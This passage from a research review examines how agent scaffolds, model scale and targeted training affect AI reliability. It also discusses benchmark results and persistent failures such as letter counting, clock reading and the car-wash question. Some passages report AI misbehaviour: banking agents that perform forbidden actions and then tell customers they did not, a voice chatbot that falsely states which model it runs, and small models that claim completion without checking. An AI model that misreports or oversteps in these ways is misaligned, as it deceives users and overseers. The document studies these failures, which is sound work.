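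They also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks, enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. In eight of 12 comparisons between two scaffolds, their intervals ruled out a gap of more than five points. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest gap, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Many of its replies hit the length limit, and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. But on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

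Scaffolds made more difference in several other studies. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 67 office tasks with documents in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code but 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores in four scaffolds differed by at most 0.009. Each score is the best of three runs, so it is a poor guide to a typical run.

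*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that included 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 in a scaffold called OpenHands and 19 in Pi, a minimal one. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi, so which model did better depended on the scaffold. The researchers counted only one run per task, but Claude Opus 5's difference of 17 tasks, or 27 percentage points, is far larger than reruns usually produce.

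*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every task four times. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax M3 averaged 87% in the Codex scaffold and 13% in Pi. On a set of 45 software tasks, it averaged 31% in Codex and did best in OpenCode, with 63%.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, had four open models handle customer requests at a simulated bank and measured how often they followed the bank's rules. Across five scaffolds, that rate varied by 1.9 points for one model and 11.5 for another. The evidence that the scaffold's effect differs between models was only suggestive ($p = 0.07$).

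The table compares the largest gap between scaffolds for any one model with the largest gap between models in any one scaffold, in percentage points.

| Study and tasks | Changing the scaffold | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 45 hard software tasks | 14 | 60 |
| *PolyWorkBench*, office tasks | 23 | 28 |
| *Finding the Right Fit*, command-line tasks | 27 | 54 |
| Zhang and colleagues, customer service (VitaBench) | 11 | 26 |
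| Zhang and colleagues, long contexts (LOCA-Bench) | 74 | 51 |
| Huyut, banking rules | 12 | 8 |

Changing the model usually mattered more than changing the scaffold, but how much more depends on how weak the weakest model is. In Liu and Han's study, the two best models in OpenCode were only 24 points apart. Huyut's four models were similar in strength, which helps explain why the scaffold mattered more in that study.

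Some of the larger scaffold effects may come from poorly connected components. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A user with a badly connected agent would still experience the failures, but such a result is weak evidence about the scaffold's design.

#### Is there a best scaffold?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured whether different scaffolds put models in the same order. On a test with very many tasks, their measure approaches

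$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance in the models' general ability and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. It is 1 if every scaffold gives the same ranking and 0.5 if fit matters as much as ability. The estimates for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. Adding more tasks would help little with this problem, because fit stays the same however long the test is. Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score.

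In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the effect of one scaffold depended heavily on the model. The paper's estimates imply that, compared with the same baseline scaffold, it multiplied one model's odds of success by about 3.6 but cut Claude Haiku's by more than half. A developer who picked a scaffold because it worked well with one model could easily make another model perform worse.

Scaffolds can affect cost more than accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that scaffolds changed success rates by at most 8 points but token costs by a factor of up to 40.

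### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

If a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, better models should gain less from it. Results from small models support this idea. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. These models often stop before creating the requested file or report success without checking, so the scaffold inspects the files and rejects a claim of completion if something is missing. A model with two billion parameters scored 0.821 with this scaffold and 0.271 with the best of three others. Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the tasks, so the tasks may have favoured it. But on 18 tasks that played no part in the design, turning off most of the completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246).

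At the other end of the range, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in every run, whichever scaffold they used.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how the scaffold's effect varies with model strength across ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On 300 software faults from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That is a difference of ten tasks, which could easily arise from rerunning the tests. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's lead was largest with the mid-strength models and almost zero with the strongest.

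On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program by trying out the original, Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with only the latest models consistently doing better in the more complex scaffold. They suggest that repairing a known fault follows a fairly fixed routine, which laboratories may have trained models to carry out. A model that has learned the routine would gain little from a scaffold that supplies it. Rebuilding a program is less familiar, and a model may need to be quite capable to make good use of extra tools.

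To see which parts helped, they added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Qwen3.7-Max started at 42.9 on ProgramBench. File tools added 4.6 points, and helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program with the original, added 5.9. General-purpose helpers lowered the score. Shortening the history lowered it by 4.9 points, and had also hurt the agents in Mittal's tests. With all the components together, the model scored 50.3, close to Claude Code's 52.3.

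Strong models can also be very sensitive to their scaffold. In *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had both the highest score and the widest range across scaffolds. This may be because developers train models to work with a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite evidence that models trained on one scaffold's records can lose up to 29 points in another. Yet in *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenHands than in Anthropic's Claude Code on the command-line tasks, and GPT-6 Astra never had its highest score in OpenAI's Codex.

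### Failures that the scaffold causes

In one case from the same study, the result depended on whether the scaffold set a time limit on commands. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. It wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for input. Pi sets no time limit by default, so the model received no further output, and the run expired after 40 minutes. A scaffold called openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and told the model that the command had timed out. Kimi then found the mistake, checked the image and passed. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

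OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating a failing action. It did this 55 times, 48 of them after Kimi kept sending an edit request without a required part. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Ordinary changes to the scaffold can prevent failures like these, which can look like weaknesses of the model.

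Scaffold updates can introduce new problems. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) report that OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week and that users who notice an agent getting worse usually blame the model. The researchers tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model, running 50 tasks twice on each release.

The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% and showed no significant upward trend. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. Noise of that size would typically spread the scores of 35 identical releases over about ten points, so the 16-point range probably includes some real changes, though fewer than would appear from a chart of the scores. Token use rose much more clearly, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

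One release solved the same 26% of tasks as the previous day's version but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presented their output to the model. The project's automated tests all passed because they checked the code, not how well the agent worked. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks before each release would have caught the increase, although it would cost more than ordinary software tests.

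### Do better scaffolds make agents more consistent?

A higher average doesn't show whether an agent's remaining failures are random or repeatable. The Princeton reliability study measured consistency but used only one scaffold for each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran each task four times, which allows a rough comparison of consistency between scaffolds.

In OpenCode, MiniMax M3 failed 37% of its runs on the 45 software tasks. It never solved 18% of the tasks, which accounts for 18 of the 37 percentage points. The other 19 come from tasks it solved in at least one run. The table gives this breakdown for all four scaffolds.

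| Scaffold | Successful runs | Failures on tasks never solved | Failures on tasks sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| Pi | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| DeepAgents | 31% | 44% | 24% |
| Codex | 31% | 44% | 25% |

The better scaffolds mainly reduced failures on tasks the agent otherwise never solved. Failures on the other tasks fell much less. So a good scaffold may help a model solve tasks it couldn't before and still leave it unreliable. This result comes from one model on a small set of tasks, and four runs are too few to separate the two kinds of failure cleanly. Still, in all 76 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues compared, some tasks succeeded on one run and failed on another.

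Most failures in the Qwen Code study were repeatable, since a second attempt after a failure would have succeeded only about 9% of the time. Two independent runs of a task with success rate $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the observed rate of disagreement implies that $p(1-p)$ averaged about 0.06. Dividing that by the 69.5% of runs that failed gives the 9%.

Huyut found a repeatable failure that no scaffold fixed. The bank's manual allowed customers to withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the agent had to work out from the dates whether the period had passed. The success rate for these requests was between 67% and 71% in all five scaffolds. One scaffold had a second copy of the model review each action. This reduced rule violations overall from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, but it didn't help with withdrawals.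 Huyut thinks the reviewer probably made the same mistake with dates as the agent.

In about a quarter of all violations, the agent carried out a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not, so a manager who read only the conversation would have seen a correct refusal. Huyut tested moderate-sized models that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might handle the dates correctly.

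### Will scaffolds become obsolete?

One view is that improving the system around the model will make agents reliable. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who helped popularise the term "harness engineering" in early 2026, recommends changing an agent's surroundings whenever it makes a mistake, so that it can't make the same mistake again. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that reliable work on long tasks depends increasingly on the software around the model. Hashimoto's method suits repeatable failures, such as a command that never returns. It is less useful for failures that nobody has noticed yet or that appear on only some runs.

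Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, took the opposite view in a June 2025 podcast interview. He expects better models to replace many of today's scaffolds, as happened when reasoning models arrived. Before then, engineers built elaborate systems that called ordinary models many times to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models did the same work from a single question, and sometimes did it better without those systems.

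A small experiment with the game Battleship fits both views. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) started with a program that tracked where the ships might be and fired at the most likely square. It won 50% of 54 games. Adding ordinary planning code raised this to 74% without any calls to a language model. But the reasoning model GPT-5-mini won 78% without the tracking or planning code, while a much larger non-reasoning model won none. When Jung and Son gave their program further layers for revising its plans, including one that sometimes called a small language model, its win rate fell to between 54% and 57%.

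Guo and colleagues expect training to move planning, tool use and checking into the model, but they don't think this will eliminate the scaffold. However capable a model is, other software has to run its commands and store its files, and an owner may want to enforce permissions with code that the model can't change. So Brown's argument is stronger for scaffolds that tell a model how to think than for those that control what it can do.

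Models may also take over writing scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini and raised its score by 0.275 on average. Results usually varied little when the builders repeated the process, but one wrong rule in a scaffold could change accuracy by tens of points. Models have been less successful at improving their own scaffolds. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) found an average gain of 2.8 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 7.0, so there may have been no gain.

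A third position is that AI systems need explicit knowledge bases, in which people write down facts and rules in a form that a program can apply. Vinay Chaudhri, a computer scientist who works on knowledge representation, argued for this in February 2026. Huyut's bank shows why this might help and why written rules alone aren't enough. When agents had to search for the manual's rules, they broke them in 17.1% of cases where the search missed the relevant section and 10.3% where it found it. Agents given the whole manual still misjudged the 14-day limit, which a short program that counted the days would have applied correctly every time.

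That works for a bank because someone has already written the rules. Many Swiss cheese failures depend on facts that nobody thinks to state, such as that a car has to be at the car wash. In 1984 the Cyc project began writing down such common-sense knowledge by hand, and it collected millions of statements. Even with that collection, a system must still find the relevant fact at the right moment, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to do in Jo's car-wash trials.

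## Do the failures disappear as models improve?

Developers can fix a model's mistake on a famous question by teaching it something general or just the answer to that question. The model gets the question right in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing it on questions that aren't famous.

### Counting letters

Users had noticed the "strawberry" mistake by 2024. By November 2025 the leading models no longer made it, though misspelled or invented words could still cause errors.

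A model that counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly can still get most other counting questions wrong. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* compares two versions of a small model, one given extra information about how each token is spelled. That version correctly counted three r's in "strawberry", while the ordinary version counted two. But on 2,450 other counting questions, the version with spelling information was right only 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version. Neither version spelled any of 100 words backwards correctly.

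Larger models count better. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to count the characters in a string. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 70% with 2 billion parameters to 88% with 9 billion and 96% with 27 billion. Long words were still a problem. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%.

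But reasoning didn't help on every task. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95% of the time without it and 89% with it. Larni and colleagues asked models for the characters between two numbered positions in a text of a few hundred words, which one line of code can do perfectly. The best model was right 6.75% of the time.

Old failures can also persist in products after the best models have improved. In a video that spread in September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, even after spelling the word out. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's explanation that voice mode ran an older model, GPT-Live-1. It can pass a question to a stronger model but hadn't done so. The user was unlikely to guess this because the chatbot had told him it was running GPT-6.

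### Comparing decimals

The 9.11 mistake became known in July 2024, and ChatGPT still made it in Karpathy's lecture seven months later. A calculator compares any two decimals correctly, so the model avoids this mistake whenever it calls one.

Outsiders have a harder time telling whether training has fixed the underlying weakness, since a developer could have trained a model on 9.11 and 9.9 specifically. A fair test would use pairs that nobody has posted, such as 3.8 and 3.12. It would also include questions where 9.11 does come after 9.9, as in software versions and numbered document sections, because a model that had only learned to prefer 9.9 would get them wrong.

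### Reading clocks

Errors in reading analogue clocks have been more persistent. When the benchmark ClockBench appeared in September 2025, The Decoder reported that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 50.1% for the best model and 90.1% for people. Some of the rise may come from changes in the test or scoring, because ClockBench's later leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the same Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher score of 18.9%.

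Reasoning seems to have lowered scores on that leaderboard. The version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the reasoning version scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. It isn't clear why, though long reasoning can't help much if the model has misread where the hands point.

Part of the problem comes from training. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisers often photograph clocks set to that time.

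Targeted training helps a great deal. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, read 16.8% of clocks to within a minute before such training and 67.2% afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model generally, scored 22.0%. So the difficulty looks more like a lack of training than a limit of the technology. But the trained model's average error was still 23.5 minutes. It read 77.6% of the clocks to within five minutes, so its error on the rest must have averaged at least about 100 minutes.

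Some evidence suggests that the newest models read clocks better. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), an October study of image generators that keep drawing clocks set to 10:10, used GPT-6.1 Sol and recent Claude models to report where the hands pointed in each picture. The researchers evidently trusted the models to do this, but two models can agree about a clock and both be wrong, so the study's procedure doesn't measure their accuracy.

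### The car question

Chatbots' results on the car-wash question have been uneven since it spread in February 2026. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, put a version of it to chatbots in March and April and again in May. In April, DeepSeek R1 worked out the right answer, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". After an update, it correctly answered "drive". Mistral's older model was right in two of three modes, but its replacement was right in none.

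With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, but all except GPT-5.4 answered correctly with it switched on. Larger models did not always do better, since a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed in both of its modes while the flagship Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three. Horrocks ran each combination of model and mode only once, so some of these differences may be due to luck, although luck is unlikely to explain four identical wrong answers.

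A later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, still had 22 models for walking and 12 for driving.

Instructions can also fix the answer, but they can fail inside a longer prompt. In Jo's experiment, it helped to tell the model to set out the situation and the goal first. When these instructions were the whole prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) then put them inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products. The model was right in six of 20 trials with one and in none with the other.

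### Steering between cones

A newer failure became public on 21 September 2026. Aditya Ramabadran, Simon Mahns and Tobias Gessler gave four general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla in an empty car park, while a person kept a foot over the brake. The models drove at about walking pace or less, and each had up to three attempts at a short, cone-marked course that a learner driver could probably complete.

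Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle* reports that eight of 11 attempts by AI models to drive a real car ended within the first 11% of the course. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way at best, Grok 4.6 got 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 6%. Some of the mistakes had little to do with steering. GPT-5.6 Sol made up a rule that a cone's colour showed which side of the course it was on, even though, according to 4troxoi's *Έβαλαν το ChatGPT να οδηγήσει αυτοκίνητο*, the instructions had explicitly warned that it did not.

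GPT-6 Astra failed halfway round the course on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 135 metres in under five and a half minutes. It had identified its mistakes as going too fast and turning too late, so it slowed down and started its turns earlier. No training took place between the attempts, so a model can sometimes correct a failure from experience within one conversation. One success in two attempts doesn't show that it would finish reliably or complete a different course.

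### Telling a cure from a patch

The best way to test whether a failure has been fixed is to use new questions that are hard for the same reason as the original but otherwise have little in common with it. They should be too recent or too numerous for developers to have trained on, and some should look like the famous question but have the opposite answer.

Li and colleagues built such a test for the car question. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. A model that answers "drive" here too may have learned only that "drive" is the safe answer to this sort of question. The test has 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a few words. In one version an unstated requirement applies, such as that the car has to be there, and in the other it doesn't. If $p_A$ is how often a model acts on the requirement when it applies, and $p_R$ how often it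 does so when it doesn't, the model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always answers "drive" has $p_A = p_R = 1$, so it scores zero. The table shows results for four of the ten models, as they were in July 2026, and for the people who validated the questions.

| | Requirement applies ($p_A$) | Requirement doesn't apply ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
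| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The people's score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the people largely agreed. The stronger models still score nearly as well, which they couldn't have done by memorising one viral question. But all ten models acted on requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so a test without the second version would have overrated them all.

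The original weakness also remained. The models were right 73% of the time when something had to be present at the destination, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement. On average, only 46% of their answers were "drive" when the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

The same method shows that some fixes don't work. On the group's earlier test, the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten rose from 66% to 75% when it was told to list the necessary conditions first. On the matched pairs, the same instruction left GPT-5.4 no better at noticing real requirements and made it about five points more likely to act on absent ones. Of the 12 combinations of three such prompts and four models, only one clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04.

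*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 new trick questions, such as a request for a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The researchers kept questions that a model had already failed, so these results don't measure everyday failure rates. Newer versions did somewhat better than the ones they replaced. Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored four points higher than GPT-5.4.

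DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in the table above, avoided only 14.4% of these traps. Li and colleagues offered models a choice between two actions, which gave them a hint that one might be wrong, whereas Wu and colleagues asked for help with a plan that could not work. So a failure can seem fixed when tested in one format but still occur in another.

Wu and colleagues also report that simple prompts close much of the gap without retraining. That may be right, since the models usually gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it directly. But every question in the benchmark contains a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every question as a trap would also raise its score.

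### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go has a longer record of attempts to fix a failure. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to amateurs. Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround that group. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. Human players learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

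In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that show the trick, training it against a succession of new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, which won most of their games against the defended programs, usually with another version of the same trick. The extra training had taught KataGo to handle the examples it saw, but not the trick in general.

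This resembles a model that can count the r's in "strawberry" but not the letters in an invented word. Go is also a favourable case for a defender, because the rules are simple and a program can generate as many practice games as needed.

However, the comparison is weak evidence about everyday failure rates. The attackers played a huge number of games looking for a weakness, while most chatbot users aren't trying to make the model fail. KataGo also had to rely on its own judgement of the board, whereas a language model can use a calculator for arithmetic. The comparison fits better where someone is searching for mistakes, for example by writing web pages to mislead agents, and a low average error rate offers little protection there.

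### The march of nines

Karpathy expects steady but slow progress. In a 2025 interview, Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked him why self-driving cars had taken so long. Karpathy answered that reliability is a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. If each nine takes an amount of work $w$, cutting the error rate from $e_0$ to $e$ takes

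$$w \log_{10}\frac{e_0}{e}.$$

He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability during his five years there. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years.

The forecast is less gloomy than it sounds. If each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, steady effort keeps cutting errors tenfold at regular intervals, and doubling the effort would halve the time between cuts. METR's latest trend suggests a faster pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a model is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, failures on short tasks should fall tenfold in about a year. But the Princeton team's reliability score rose much more slowly, so it is far from clear that real agents are gaining a nine a year.

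Patel objected that much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive their surroundings and show some common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy doubted how much of this the models really provide, since they still have many gaps. He also argued that mistakes in important software can do as much harm as a crash, and that programming covers far more situations than driving. But he agreed that software is much easier to change and deploy than anything physical. He said his figure of a decade for dependable agents was an intuition from about 15 years of watching other predictions.

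### Are some errors unavoidable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no amount of scale can remove every error. Their first proof uses an old technique called diagonalisation. Number all possible models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible questions $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Now define the correct answer to question $s_i$ as something other than what model $h_i$ says:

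$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i).$$

Every model is then wrong about at least one question. The proof is valid, but its "correct" answers are defined only to contradict the models. They have nothing to do with facts such as how many r's are in a word or when a voter has to register. The proof also applies to any other computer program that answers questions.

The next theorem extends this from one error per model to infinitely many. The printed proof mistakenly assigns question $k$ to model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so each model still gets only one question. The proof works if successive questions go to models 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on, because each model then gets infinitely many questions.

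Another result concerns a real problem, telling whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can always do this, so a model that answers "yes" or "no" to every such question must be wrong infinitely often. The theorem doesn't cover a model that can also answer "I don't know".

Infinitely many errors can still be very rare, so Mohsin and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" doesn't follow. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the whole numbers from one to a million. A model that failed only on powers of ten would fail on infinitely many inputs, yet a user who asked about random numbers up to a million would see about one error in 140,000 questions. The theorems also don't cover the failures in this record, since short programs can count letters and compare decimals without ever being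 wrong.

### Can training outrun new failures?

People could stop noticing failures before models become perfect. The number of failures they see is roughly the number of times they use a model multiplied by its error rate. If the error rate falls tenfold while use grows tenfold, the total stays the same, but each user gets far more good answers between failures. The optimistic case is that training now reduces errors faster than people extend their use of models to harder work.

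The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that failures do disappear as models improve. At least two people without special training had solved each game, yet ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models settled on a wrong theory of a game or never turned the right one into a plan. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, which is still a very large improvement within one year.

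Astra also shows how a new model can get worse in some ways. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to its release. People with hard problems in mathematics and science were often delighted, but many others found that it misread what they wanted, a fault Mowshowitz thought models no longer had. At the company Every, which tests new models on its own work, nobody who tried Astra switched to it, and the staff found that it stopped too soon when building software. These are impressions rather than measurements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said making the models nicer to work with is a priority for upcoming releases.

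A fair test of whether failures disappear as models improve would need a new random sample of what people ask for each model, graded the same way every time. Famous failures can't replace that sample, because developers hear about them first and can fix them.
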